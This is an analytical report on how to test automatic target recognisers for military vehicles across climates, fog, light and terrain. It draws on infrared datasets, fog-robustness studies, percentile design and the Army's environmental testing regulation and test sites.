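Public evidence on military targets comes mostly from one infrared database, which the U.S. Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded in a desert. A mid-wave infrared camera filmed ten types of military and civilian vehicle, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and a sports utility vehicle, by day and by night at distances of up to 5 km. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used four of these types to test a modified YOLOv5 that both finds a vehicle and names its type.

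When trained and tested at 5 km, the detector scored 99.5 percent at night and 88.3 percent by day. An earlier model that Safdar and colleagues use for comparison had a similar gap, scoring 99.5 and 85.5 percent, which suggests that the daytime images were harder. One possible reason is that mid-wave cameras also pick up reflected sunlight, as Lenhard and colleagues note in their review of thermal datasets. Sunlit rocks and soil also add clutter.

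Both scores probably overestimate performance on new footage, because a detector could do well on these tests by memorizing the scene. The database has one video for each vehicle at each distance by day and one by night, so training and test images at the same distance must come from the same one-minute videos, in which neighbouring images are nearly identical. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (Arif and Mahalanobis, 2020) also describes each vehicle as driving two full circles, so most views of it occur twice.

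A change of distance removed much of this advantage. After training at 1 to 2.5 km, the detector scored 99.6 percent on other images from those distances and 37.7 percent at 3 km. The vehicle is only about 17 percent smaller in the image at 3 km than at 2.5 km, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the drop. The 3 km images also came from videos the detector had not trained on, with a different part of the desert behind the vehicle. At 3 km, the detector scored highest on the tank, at 62 percent, and lowest on the pickup, at 16 percent.

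The loss was smaller when the detector only had to find a vehicle without classifying it. After training at 4 to 4.5 km, it scored 73.3 percent at 5 km.

These recordings cannot be assigned to a climatic category with confidence, because Safdar and colleagues describe the environment as a desert but do not give the site or the dates. A desert may be in the Hot or Basic category, and even Yuma only just qualifies as Hot. A researcher with access to the database could probably determine the category. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), the database includes weather data and the temperature difference between each target and its background. Access is limited to researchers in NATO countries.

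### How much accuracy varies within and between categories

Scores vary widely within the Basic category. The winner of the Danish competition scored between 0.26 and 0.48 in different months at a single harbour. The desert recordings show a gap of 11 percentage points between day and night at one distance. That gap also lies within one category, whichever category that is, because the recordings come from the same site.

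These ranges depend on how the detectors were trained, so they are not fixed for the category. The Danish detectors were trained on only one month of data to make seasonal changes visible. Adding the March images reduced YOLOv5's gap between January and August from 0.31 to 0.26. A detector trained on a full year would probably vary less.

There is no usable comparison between categories. The 88 percent from the desert and the 0.48 from Denmark do not show that deserts are easier, because the targets, cameras, distances and scoring rules were all different, and the desert test reused videos from training.

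A fair comparison would need the same vehicles, the same camera and an unchanged detector at several sites. The Army could film at Yuma for Hot, at Fort Greely for Cold, and in Maryland and Panama for Basic, at several times of day and in several months. It could then check whether results differ more between categories than within them.

Suppose four recordings in the Basic category score 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35, and four in Cold score 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so Cold is harder on average. But the scores within each category span 0.40, and category accounts for only 9 percent of the total variation. A tester who knew the category of a ninth recording could predict its score only slightly better than one who did not.

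Real results could be quite different. A detector trained only in Panama would have no examples of snow and might fail almost completely at Fort Greely in January. The climatic category would then account for much more of the variation in accuracy. The detector might also fail in Maryland after a snowfall, and that failure would count as variation within the Basic category.

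## Does designing to a rare extreme work for recognition as it does for hardware?

Designing to a rare extreme works only partly for recognition. The method is suitable when testers can rank conditions from mild to severe and an item that copes with severe conditions also copes with milder ones. Engines in hot weather meet these requirements fairly well. Recognition meets them for some single factors, such as fog, but not for many combinations of factors or for backgrounds, which have no order of severity. The Army applied the method to temperature, but a tester could apply it to a factor that affects images more, such as visibility.

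### The reasoning behind a percentile

An agency that designs by percentile first decides how often it will accept an item failing because of the weather. It then looks up the value that the weather exceeds that often and tests the item there. If a truck runs at 49°C, the agency infers that it will also run at 45°C and 35°C. One hot test therefore covers nearly all the warm hours of the worst month, and the agency tests for cold separately.

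Designing to a rare extreme requires a variable that runs from mild to severe, with harm that rises along with it. Someone must also accept that the item may fail during some share of hours. In their desert study, Gringorten and Sissenwine explicitly assumed that the military might operate anywhere on earth in the hottest season and that "1 percent inoperability is acceptable".

They also assumed that equipment would get hotter in the places with the hottest air than in the sunniest ones. Air temperature was a reasonable variable to rank places by, but ranking them by sunlight would have produced a different worst site, because high deserts have stronger sunlight and cooler air than low ones.

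### Hardware fits the premises only roughly

Repeated freezing and thawing causes damage around 0°C, so a seal could survive steady cold at −46°C and still crack in a damp German winter. Vibration can also do the most harm at a frequency in the middle of its range, because a bracket may shake violently there and barely move at higher or lower frequencies. Engineers handle such exceptions with extra tests, such as the freeze-thaw method in MIL-STD-810 and vibration tests that sweep across frequencies.

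Stresses also combine. *MIL-STD-810 Combined Environments Testing*, by Delserro Engineering Solutions, describes a method that applies temperature, altitude, humidity, vibration and electrical power together to airborne electronics. The combination may cause failures that separate tests would miss. Ryerson and colleagues report that Army equipment has failed in recent operations because the atmosphere and the terrain acted on it together.

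Percentile design has been useful despite these exceptions because engineers mostly know where to look for them. They know what cold does to rubber, for example, from physics and decades of broken parts. They have much less theory and experience to help them predict where a recogniser will fail.

### Failures at moderate values

Thermal crossover is a clear exception for recognition. In a thermal image, a steel panel on open ground stands out most at the coldest and hottest hours of the day and vanishes in between, so a recogniser could pass tests at both temperature extremes and still miss the panel at milder temperatures. Snow might pose a similar problem, because bare ground and complete snow cover are both fairly even backgrounds, while melting snow can leave dark patches the size of a truck.

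The crossover problem disappears if the tester ranks the hours by thermal contrast instead of temperature, because zero contrast is then the most severe value. Some of the cases where designing to a rare extreme fails therefore come from ranking by the wrong variable, and choosing a better one can make the method work.

Fog density is a promising variable of this kind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog at ten densities to visible-light images of drones recorded by day and by night. They tested two versions of a YOLOv5 detector, one trained only on clear images and the other on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The table gives the mean average precision at some of these densities.

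| Fog density | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both detectors lost accuracy with each increase in fog density, so a detector that passed in the thickest fog would very probably have passed in thinner fog too. But neither came close to passing, and a failure in the thickest fog does not show at what density a detector starts to fail. At a density of 0.07, halfway up the scale, a straight line between the scores at the two ends gives about 0.3 for both detectors. One scored 0.19 and the other 0.46, although they differed only in their training images.

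Levy Birkental and colleagues report that accuracy drops most steeply at the onset of fog. That result depends on how they spaced the fog densities, because the first step, from 0 to 0.05, is five times as large as each later one. Per unit of density, the detector trained on clear images lost accuracy more than twice as fast between 0.05 and 0.07 as between 0 and 0.05. They are still right that comparing only clear images with very foggy ones would misjudge where detection fails.

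An engine built for the worst heat usually has a margin on a mild day, but a recogniser trained on the worst images may not be prepared for all milder ones. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that detectors trained for light or moderate fog sometimes matched or beat one trained only on very heavy fog.

Different kinds of weather are even harder to put on one scale. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector of road vehicles found fewer objects in rain than in fog and was least stable at night. For drones, fog was worse than rain. Levy Birkental and colleagues found that their thickest fog cut a detector's score to 0.05. They compare this with an earlier test of the same type of detector, in which torrential rain cut the score from 0.96 to 0.48. The rankings probably differ partly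 because the experiments used different amounts of rain and fog, and nobody has defined how much rain is equivalent to a given amount of fog.

### Several moderate conditions at once

A recogniser can also fail when several ordinary conditions coincide. Suppose it needs a truck's contrast to be at least 5 times the image noise, and the ratio is 20 in good conditions. Haze and wet soil behind the truck each halve the contrast, and dusk doubles the noise. Any one of these conditions reduces the ratio to 10 and any two reduce it to 5, so the recogniser still finds the truck. With all three, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the recogniser misses the truck.

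If each of three conditions occurs in 20 percent of hours, independently of the others, all three coincide in 0.8 percent of hours, or about 6 hours in a 31-day month. The combination is about as rare as a 1-percent value, although none of the conditions is unusual alone. A recogniser could pass a separate test of each factor at its own 1-percent value and still fail in those 6 hours. In practice the factors are not independent, since fog, for example, often forms at night. A tester would therefore need records of how often conditions occur together, which separate percentiles do not provide.

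*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a driving simulation in which stop sign detection broke down severely when extreme weather coincided with a tree partly covering the sign. This single case does not separate the effects of the weather and the tree.

### Between the tested points

Percentile design also depends on nothing surprising happening between the values tested in a laboratory. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that traditional engineers can rely on this because continuous functions describe their products, so small changes in input cause small changes in output. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and working well at two inputs does not guarantee that it will work well between them. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, says that ordinary testing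 is based on the assumption that such gaps carry little risk.

Parnas was writing about hand-written programs for missile defence, and a neural network does not fit neatly into either of his classes. Its internal scores usually change continuously with the pixels, but they can change very steeply. The last step is also a threshold, so with a cut-off of 0.5, a box appears on the screen at a confidence of 0.51 but not at 0.49. In a sample image from the fog experiment, the detector trained on clear images found a drone at fog densities of 0.05 and 0.06, but missed it at 0.07 and at every higher density.

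Averages over many images are steadier than results on single images. Both detectors' scores fell at each of the ten densities, with no sudden recovery or collapse. Closely spaced tests can therefore give a reasonable estimate of average accuracy for conditions between those tested, as long as only one factor varies. They can't show that the recogniser will find a particular truck, or what happens when something else in the scene changes.

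### Average error and dangerous conditions

Frequency of occurrence can help a tester to estimate how many errors a recogniser will make overall. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, set out the calculation for automated driving:

average error = Σ p(c) e(c)

Here p(c) is the share of cases that occur in condition c, and e(c) is the error rate in that condition. Every case must fall under exactly one condition.

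Suppose a recogniser misses 2 percent of trucks in clear weather, which covers 95 percent of hours, and 40 percent in fog, which covers the other 5 percent. If trucks appear at the same hourly rate in both, the average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.019 + 0.020 = 0.039, or 3.9 percent. About half of all misses therefore occur in the 5 percent of hours that are foggy.

The 3.9 percent error rate is useful for estimating how many trucks the system will miss in a year, but the risk for a crew about to drive into fog is ten times as high. A percentile rule that accepted failure in the worst 5 percent of hours would also mislead, because it would exclude the fog. The error rate in the remaining hours would be 2 percent, but half of the misses would fall outside the requirement.

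Accepting some hours of failure is also riskier for a recogniser than for a truck. A crew knows when its engine will not start, but it may not notice that a recogniser has missed a truck, because the display may show an ordinary picture with no box. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that learned models can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and suggests monitors that prevent use of the system in conditions where it is unreliable. If such a monitor worked well, the crew would lose the use of the recogniser during the foggy hours instead of relying on it while its errors went unnoticed. That loss of use is much closer to what Gringorten and Sissenwine meant by inoperability.

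One test set can measure both average error and error in the worst conditions. Testers can include far more foggy images than the weather would provide, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the average. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with one truck in each. If the images are collected in proportion to the weather, 950 are clear and 50 are foggy, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the average but 14 points for fog. If the set instead has 500 of each, and the tester weights the clear results by 0.95 and the foggy results by 0.05, the margin for fog falls to 4 points and the margin for the average hardly changes.

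Large public datasets can have the opposite problem, because they may contain very few examples of rare conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a detector on road images that included 24,650 people. The detector found 65.3 percent of them overall and 65.0 percent of those in clear daylight. Only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and it found 5 of them (23 percent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 43 percent, but even 43 percent is far below the average. Those 22 people account for only 17 of the 8,549 misses, so the overall score would barely change without them.

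Herd and colleagues make a separate performance estimate for each situation, with its own uncertainty, and weight the estimates by how often the situations occur. Their data contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. Their method estimates a detection rate of 33 percent for that situation instead of zero and marks the estimate as highly uncertain, so the tester knows to collect more images.

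Another approach is to search for failures directly. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) describes a program that learned to find likely weather disturbances that cause large errors in tracking other vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Such a search can find a dangerous condition that nobody thought to list, but it does not give an average error rate because it deliberately looks for failures.

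### Weather hours and mission hours

The weight p(c) should describe the conditions in which the recogniser will be used, and weather records may not provide that. Soldiers choose when to operate, and so do their opponents. Here is the same recogniser, with 2 percent error in clear air and 40 percent in fog, on missions with different amounts of fog:

| Share of mission hours in fog | Average error | Share of misses that occur in fog |
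|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 51% |
| 25% | 11.5% | 87% |
| 50% | 21% | 95% |

All four rows could describe the same place in the same month. The first might describe a unit that stays in camp when it is foggy, and the last a unit whose enemy attacks in fog. The German army did this in December 1944, when it timed its Ardennes offensive for a spell of fog and low cloud that kept most Allied aircraft on the ground for the first week.

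Extreme heat hampers vehicles on both sides, but fog that prevents a recogniser from detecting targets helps whoever is hiding from it. An opponent who learned that a system's requirement excluded the foggiest 5 percent of hours could wait for those hours to act. Parnas noted that in missile defence, an enemy could change the characteristics of its weapons on the day of battle. New camouflage could likewise change a recogniser's error rate even if the weather stayed the same.

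The system's own behaviour also affects exposure. Salay and colleagues note that a vehicle whose detector does poorly on busy roads could be designed to avoid them. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates how often automated vehicles will fail, makes both the perception error rate and the chance of a dangerous traffic situation depend on the type of driving, such as highway or city.

Percentile design deliberately uses the worst month to find a severe value, but an estimate of total errors needs the frequencies for the whole period of use. A place with fog in 5 percent of its November hours might have it in only 1 percent of hours over the year. Using the November figure for the whole year would put the average error at 3.9 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

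### Percentiles of visibility, light and contrast

The best argument for the method is that its faults come largely from using temperature, which a buyer could replace with visibility. The buyer might require the recogniser to find 90 percent of trucks at 300 metres in all but the foggiest 5 percent of hours in the worst month, accepting failure in about 37 hours of a 31-day month. The tester would look up the visibility that marks this 5 percent limit and test the recogniser at that visibility.

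A limit set by percentile is much clearer than a promise that a system works "in all weather". If the limit turned out to be a visual range of 200 metres, a daylight camera would have almost no chance of showing a truck at 300 metres. The buyer would know before the purchase that they had to accept a shorter distance or more lost hours, or pay for another kind of sensor.

An agreed limit also makes products comparable. Versions of the military climate standard before MIL-STD-210B did not express their extremes as design goals, according to the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories' *Synopsis of Background Material for MIL-STD-210B, Climatic Extremes for Military Equipment* (1974). As a result, equipment that one service had adopted for worldwide use was often unacceptable to the others. Buyers of recognisers could have a similar problem if each supplier chose its own fog conditions for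 testing.

A search found no published standard or experiment that uses weather percentiles to set test conditions for a recogniser. Salay and colleagues come closest, proposing to use weather-bureau records to set upper and lower limits on how often poor visibility, precipitation and different levels of sunlight occur. But they use these frequencies to weight error rates, not to choose a severe value for a test.

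The data for such a standard are uneven:

| Variable | Possible source of hourly values | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Airport weather records | Airports stand on open ground, which may be less foggy than a nearby valley |
| Natural light | Positions of the sun and moon, with cloud records | Shade from trees and buildings, and artificial light |
| Contrast | Images of the target in place, from the same type of camera | Almost no long records, and the values change with the target and its background |

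The tester would also need error rates measured at known visual ranges. The fog experiment cannot provide these because Levy Birkental and colleagues put the thickest fog at the centre of each image instead of basing it on the real distance to each object, so their fog densities don't correspond to visual ranges in metres. New measurements should be closely spaced around the chosen limit, because accuracy can fall steeply over a narrow range.

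Even an accurate visual range may not describe fog well enough for every sensor. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared two ways of simulating fog for lidar, one using visual range alone and one that also included droplet sizes. The two gave similar detection accuracy in moderate fog but clearly different accuracy in strong fog. A percentile limit would usually fall in strong fog, where visual range alone is least adequate.

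Percentiles do not work for conditions with no natural order. Water, forest and city streets do not range from mild to severe, so none of them can be the 1-percent extreme. Rarity does not identify the hardest backgrounds either, since the thermal drone detector did worst against the backgrounds most common in its training images.

A tester could rank backgrounds by a recogniser's measured error, but would first have to test it against all of them, which is the work a percentile is meant to save. The ranking might also change with the next version of the model. Salay and colleagues say that developers have to recheck their error limits whenever they change the component. An afternoon at 49°C is severe for almost any truck, whereas the difficulty of a forest background may depend on the recogniser.

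## Does the Army's later climate-and-terrain framework supply what the categories leave out?

The later framework supplies a good part of what the categories leave out. A 2008 draft revision of AR 70-38 divided the world by vegetation as well as climate, and listed fog, dust, snow cover and dense forest among the factors to consider in testing. These affect an image much more directly than air temperature. But the draft's list omits darkness, the height of the sun, buildings and the variety of targets, and fog can never score high under its method of ranking risks. The Army's 2020 edition also has a framework of climate and terrain factors, but the draft's numbers may not apply to it.

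### Criticism from the regulation's maintainers

Critics of the regulation's 1979 edition included Charles Ryerson and Leander Page of the Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory, the part of the Army Corps of Engineers that maintained the regulation. Ryerson and colleagues wrote that daily cycles of temperature, humidity and sunlight were often inadequate as design standards, because they could not describe the complete environment of any real place. They also thought the regulation reflected the Cold War, when the Army expected to fight in Europe.

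Their main evidence was that equipment had failed where atmosphere and terrain acted together, but they gave no examples. *Developing Science-Based Testing* (McDonald, Spears and colleagues, 2012) describes one such failure. Troops reported that their M16 and M4 rifles kept malfunctioning in dust, and an analysis traced the jamming to a chemical reaction between desert dust and gun lubricant. Standard dust chambers use ground silica, which is abrasive but clean and unreactive. Desert dust also contains salts, carbonates, iron oxides and clays, so a rifle could pass the chamber test and still jam in the desert.

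McDonald, Bacon and colleagues (2009), in *Global Physiographic and Climatic Maps to Support Revision of Environmental Testing Guidelines*, wrote that the older approach gave too little weight to seasons, patterns of rain and snow, vegetation and terrain. They were writing about equipment in general, but all four factors can also change what a camera records.

The Natural Environments Test Office at Yuma Proving Ground, which had an interest in more outdoor testing, funded both the maps and the paper by Ryerson and colleagues. The rifle failure is stronger evidence than their general statements because it has a known cause that the dust normally used in test chambers would not reproduce.

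### The 2008 draft

The draft's framework came from ecology. Doe, Bailey and colleagues presented it in *Natural Environments for Testing and Training*, at an Army conference in 2006, as a way to compare the Army's bases with places where it might fight. Robert Bailey had mapped the world's ecological regions, partly from older climate maps by Wladimir Köppen, who used vegetation as a sign of climate because he had few long-term weather records.

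The draft divides the world into four large environments (Polar, Humid Temperate, Humid Tropical and Dry) and then into 19 smaller ones. Fifteen of these closely match Bailey's divisions. The drafters added mountains, coasts, hot-humid coastal deserts and the sea because they cause particular problems for military equipment.

The draft framework separates some places that the 1979 categories group together. Panama's rainforest and Maryland's woodland are both in Basic, but the draft puts the first in Humid Tropical and the second in Humid Temperate. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center notes that the draft's Polar environment leaves out a large area of steppe in south-central Asia that the 1979 edition puts in Cold.

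Within the Polar category, Tundra averages below 10°C in every month, while Subarctic has one to three warmer months. Their boundary nearly coincides with the northern limit of trees. A difference of a degree or two in July hardly matters to an engine, but spruces can conceal a truck only on the Subarctic side.

For each environment, the draft tabulates natural factors that affect equipment. There are 22 in its risk tables, of which 12 are atmospheric, 8 concern terrain and 2 are biological. These are some of the entries for Tundra:

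| Factor | Value for Tundra |
|---|---|
| Low and high temperature (5 percent extremes) | −53°C and 29°C |
| Fog, ice fog or whiteout | 32 days a year on average |
| Average visibility | 13 miles (21 km) |
| Snow cover | Persistent |
| Surface water | Covers 50 percent in summer, as lakes, swamps and bogs |
| Surface ice | Covers 50 percent in winter |
| Vegetation | Grass, sedges and brush |
| Most common landform | Low interior plain, 40 percent of the area |

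A tester could learn more about the scene from this table than from the word "Cold". The table indicates open ground, with standing water in summer and ice in winter, and almost nothing tall enough to hide a vehicle.

The visibility figures are harder to use because a yearly average does not show how bad the worst days are. If the visual range is about 13 miles (21 km), about 91 percent of the light from a truck 500 metres away reaches the camera. But the yearly average would also be about 13 miles if visibility were 14 miles on 333 days and 0.2 miles (about 320 metres) on the other 32, when almost none of the truck's light would get through.

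The tester cannot convert the count of 32 days into the hours that a percentile requires, because a foggy day might have one hour of fog or 24. The count also combines conditions that affect a camera differently. A dark truck remains visible in a whiteout, but thick fog can hide it completely.

### What the 2020 edition adopted

The U.S. Army issued its revision on 26 June 2020, more than eleven years after the draft. According to its scope statement, the regulation provides climate and terrain factors and describes a "global operational environment" framework. It also describes operational environment analogs, which allow direct comparisons between areas where the Army has bases or might deploy. Developers have to consider the natural environment when they write requirements, mission profiles and design criteria.

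The draft's central idea therefore survived. The scope statement does not give the number of environments or factors, and it mentions neither biological factors nor a risk matrix. About 70 Army commands still had to review the draft, so its details could have changed considerably. A test plan that uses the draft's 19 environments, 22 factors or risk scores should cite the draft, not the 2020 edition.

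### The draft's risk matrix for small arms

The draft ranks environmental risks by multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5:

risk = likelihood × vulnerability

Likelihood is how readily a factor occurs at a severe level in one of the four large environments. A 5 means the factor is nearly certain to reach an extreme value for prolonged periods, a 3 means it is likely to come near an extreme value, and a 1 means it is unlikely to occur. Vulnerability is how badly the factor affects a class of equipment, and the rating often comes from the record of similar equipment. A score of 20 to 25 is high, 12 to 19 is medium and 1 to 11 is low.

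Dust has a likelihood of 5 in the Dry environment, and small arms have a vulnerability to it of 4. The risk is 5 × 4 = 20, which is high. In Humid Tropical, the likelihood of dust is 1, so the risk is only 4. The highest score for small arms is 25, for dense vegetation in Humid Tropical.

Small arms face three high risks in Polar environments, three in Dry and five in Humid Tropical, but none in Humid Temperate. They face ten medium risks there, including rain, mud and snow, and Ryerson and colleagues warn that medium risks may combine into a high one. The absence of high risks therefore does not make the temperate environment safe for small arms.

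Four entries in the published matrix are wrong. Mud and surface water each have a likelihood of 2 in Polar and Dry, and a vulnerability of 5, so they should score 10 instead of the 8 printed. The mistake changes no conclusions, since 8 and 10 are both low scores.

### The same matrix for a recogniser

Ryerson and colleagues give a worked matrix only for small arms. The table below combines their likelihoods with invented vulnerability ratings for a recogniser that uses a daylight camera.

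| Factor | Vulnerability | Polar | Humid Temperate | Dry | Humid Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, ice fog or whiteout | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Dense vegetation | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Snow or ice on the ground | 4 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Dust | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Medium to heavy rain | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| High temperature | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Some of these results are sensible. Following the high scores, a tester would film trucks in jungle, on snow and in desert dust. The score for high temperature in Dry falls from 20 for small arms to 5, because warm air by itself changes an image very little. The camera and its computer would need a separate matrix, with a higher rating for heat.

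The problem is fog, which the matrix can never rate as a high risk. Fog has a likelihood of 3 in the Polar and Humid Temperate environments and 1 in the other two. Even a recogniser that failed completely in fog, with a vulnerability of 5, would therefore score at most 3 × 5 = 15, which is a medium risk. The matrix does give small arms a lower score than a recogniser, at most 3, because their vulnerability to fog is 1.

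In the table, fog in Humid Temperate has the same score as rain in Humid Tropical, although fog has a vulnerability of 5 and rain only 3. Multiplying the ratings lets a low likelihood offset severe harm. That may be acceptable for dividing a repair budget, but it hides the danger to a crew driving into fog. A tester could add a rule that any factor with a vulnerability of 5 must have its own test unless it is absent from the area of use.

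Testers still need to consider factors with a medium score. Ryerson and colleagues say it is important to expose equipment to medium as well as high terrain risks, because laboratory tests for them do not always exist. This advice does not strictly cover fog, which they list as an atmospheric factor, but the reason applies equally well to recognition in fog.

The four environments are also too large for some of their ratings to hold locally. The coast of the Namib Desert in south-western Africa has frequent fog, yet it falls in the Dry environment, where the likelihood of fog is rated 1. A recogniser with a vulnerability of 5 to fog would get a low score of 5 there. If a tester replaced the 1 with a local rating of 4, the score would be 20.

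Vulnerability is also hard to rate, because the draft assigns one set of ratings to a whole class of equipment. In the fog experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, two versions of the same detector performed very differently in the same fog because they were trained on different images. Rifles of the same design differ much less. A single rating for "recognisers" couldn't describe both detectors, and retraining either one could make its rating out of date.

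### Darkness and low sun

The 22 factors don't include darkness or the angle of the sun. The closest is solar radiation, which has a likelihood of 5 in Dry and 2 in Polar. That order makes sense for equipment that strong sun heats or degrades, but a daylight camera can have too little light in the far north.

The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center names low sun and long winter darkness as identifying features of cold regions. Its table of Polar conditions lists light in the coldest month as "very limited" in Tundra and "limited" in Subarctic. Air University's *Polar Nights, White Nights, and Normal Days and Nights* puts the polar night in the Russian Arctic at about 40 days and the period of continuous daylight at 62.

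Adding darkness to the matrix would not help much in choosing where to test. Night falls in all four environments, so its likelihood would probably be 5 in each, and a daylight camera with a vulnerability of 5 would score 25 everywhere. A tester could correctly conclude from that score that they should test at night, but they couldn't use a map of environments to choose the hours. Thermal crossover raises the same difficulty for a thermal camera.

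### Test sites that resemble other places

An operational environment analog is a test area whose climate and terrain resemble those of a possible deployment area. The Army cannot test a vehicle in every country where it might fight, so it looks for similar ground that it can use. These are its main centres for natural environments, with their places in the 2008 draft:

| Type of centre | Location | Environment in the draft |
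|---|---|---|
| Desert | Yuma, Arizona | Dry; tropical or subtropical desert |
| Cold | Fort Greely, Alaska | Polar; subarctic |
| Temperate | Aberdeen, Maryland | Humid Temperate; subtropical |
| Tropical | Hawaii, Panama and Suriname | Humid Tropical; mostly rainforest |

The list of tropical sites has changed since Ryerson and colleagues wrote. Their list included Honduras, but a recruitment page from ATEC, the Army's test command, has Suriname in its place. By May 2024 the Army had also renamed the Cold Regions Test Center the Arctic Regions Test Center.

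The centres can test the same vehicle in very different surroundings. Schauer (2025), in *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to Army continuous transformation*, reports that the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a new personnel carrier, has been tested extensively in Arizona, Alaska and Panama. On Yuma's roughly 320 km of surveyed courses, testers can identify the exact place and terrain where a fault occurred. If a vehicle like this carried a recogniser, records of place and terrain could also help explain why the recogniser missed a target.

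Aberdeen offers more variety within one site. Its temperature ranges from about −18°C on the coldest winter days to 38°C on the hottest summer days, according to the magazine The Proof (2024), and equipment there is exposed to dust, mud, snow and ice. The 1979 scheme classes all of these conditions as Basic, so a tester who filmed at Aberdeen throughout the year could record much of the variation within that category.

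### How close the match has to be

The Cold Regions Test Center wrote in 2009 that places in the same military environment could be compared directly, and that accessible sites could accurately represent other parts of the world. That claim is too strong for machine-learned recognition. Low interior plains cover 40 percent of the world's tundra, so a test site on one has a different landform from most tundra. McDonald, Bacon and colleagues also warn that their global maps are too coarse for detailed work on a particular site. They planned two further stages, first comparing an environment with similar land under US control and then studying individual test courses.

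Whether two places match also depends on what is being tested. Researchers have compared landforms and soils at Yuma with those of Iraq and Afghanistan. Gilbert (2024), in *YPG partners to conduct environmental research at all three test sites*, reports that Yuma has soil similar to the fine "moon dust" of Iraq. This makes Yuma a good place to test an engine's air filter. The similarity is also useful for testing recognition of buried bombs, because disturbed soil can show up in a thermal image, and researchers helped build sites at Yuma for calibrating sensors that look for it. But similar soil is weaker evidence that a truck will be equally easy to find in both places, since that also depends on plants, buildings and light.

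Army camouflage tests are a better model because, like machine-learned perception, they depend on how a target looks against its background. The U.S. Army's *TOP 01-1-025* (2016), a procedure for testing camouflage with human observers, describes suitable terrain by type (woodland, desert or snow-covered ground) rather than by air temperature.

One camouflage study came very close to the kind of test a recogniser needs. Soldier Systems Daily's *Military Overwhites Put to the Test at Tobyhanna Army Depot* describes how researchers photographed soldiers in white snow uniforms at an Army depot in Pennsylvania. The Corps of Engineers had found that the depot's terrain resembled possible battlefields in the Baltic region. The team also used sites in West Virginia and New York, and planned to ask hundreds of soldiers to find the person in each picture. A recogniser could be tested on the same pictures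 in much the same way.

Even where the terrain matches, the light in Pennsylvania would differ from the light in Latvia. In late January, the noon sun is about 30° high at Tobyhanna but only 14° high at the latitude of Riga. A soldier 1.8 metres tall would therefore cast a noon shadow about 3 metres long at the depot and 7 metres long in Latvia. The researchers could match Latvia's lower noon sun by taking photographs at the depot a little over three hours before or after noon.

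### What a matching site cannot provide

A good analog provides the real ground, plants and weather that a test chamber cannot, but it does not provide foreign towns. The draft's factors are all natural, so two deserts can match on every one even if one is empty and the other is full of villages. This could matter a great deal, since the thermal drone detector tested by Lenhard and colleagues missed far more drones against buildings than against water. The Army builds mock villages for training, but a few of these cannot represent the range of materials and street layouts in a real region.

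The site does not supply the targets either. If the recogniser has to distinguish an enemy's trucks from civilian ones, somebody has to bring both kinds to Alaska or Panama, in several colours and with different loads. A test with only two trucks could show whether the recogniser finds those two in many scenes, but not how it handles other truck models.

If the training images also come from Yuma, a recogniser could learn the appearance of Yuma's hills and roads, and a test there would overestimate its performance in another desert. Using different courses for training and testing would reduce this risk, but testing in a second desert would give better evidence. Gilbert reports that some of Yuma's once rocky and steep courses have worn down over the years, so a repeat of an old test may not have quite the same background.

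Good weather at a test site can be a disadvantage. ATEC advertises 360 flying days a year at Yuma, which is convenient for aircraft trials but suggests that fog and low cloud are rare. Even at a site with the Tundra average of 32 foggy days a year, a two-week visit could easily miss them. If foggy days were spread evenly through the year and occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in 14 days would be (1 − 32/365)^14, or about 28 percent. In practice they tend to come in spells and seasons, so a visit at the wrong time of year would be much more likely to miss them.

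Winter can also end early. Schauer (2025), in *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center*, describes a test of cold-weather clothing at Fort Greely that an early spring interrupted. The testers moved it to a climatic chamber at Yuma that could produce the cold they needed. A team filming trucks in snow in Alaska would have to wait for the next winter or find snow somewhere else.

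## What would a fuller coverage specification contain?

A fuller specification would list the states of the target, sensor and surroundings that can change a recogniser's result, with climate category as one entry among several. It would also define which combinations of these states a test must include and how many independent encounters each combination needs. Specialists in military target recognition, automated driving and software testing have each worked out part of such a specification.

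### Target, sensor and environment

Engineers who work on automatic target recognition, the military term for software that finds and identifies targets in sensor data, sort operating conditions into target, sensor and environment conditions. For a truck, the target conditions include its model, paint and load, and whether its engine is warm. The sensor conditions include the waveband, resolution and viewing angle. The environment conditions include the light, the weather, the background and anything that hides the truck. Climate category describes only a small part of the environment.

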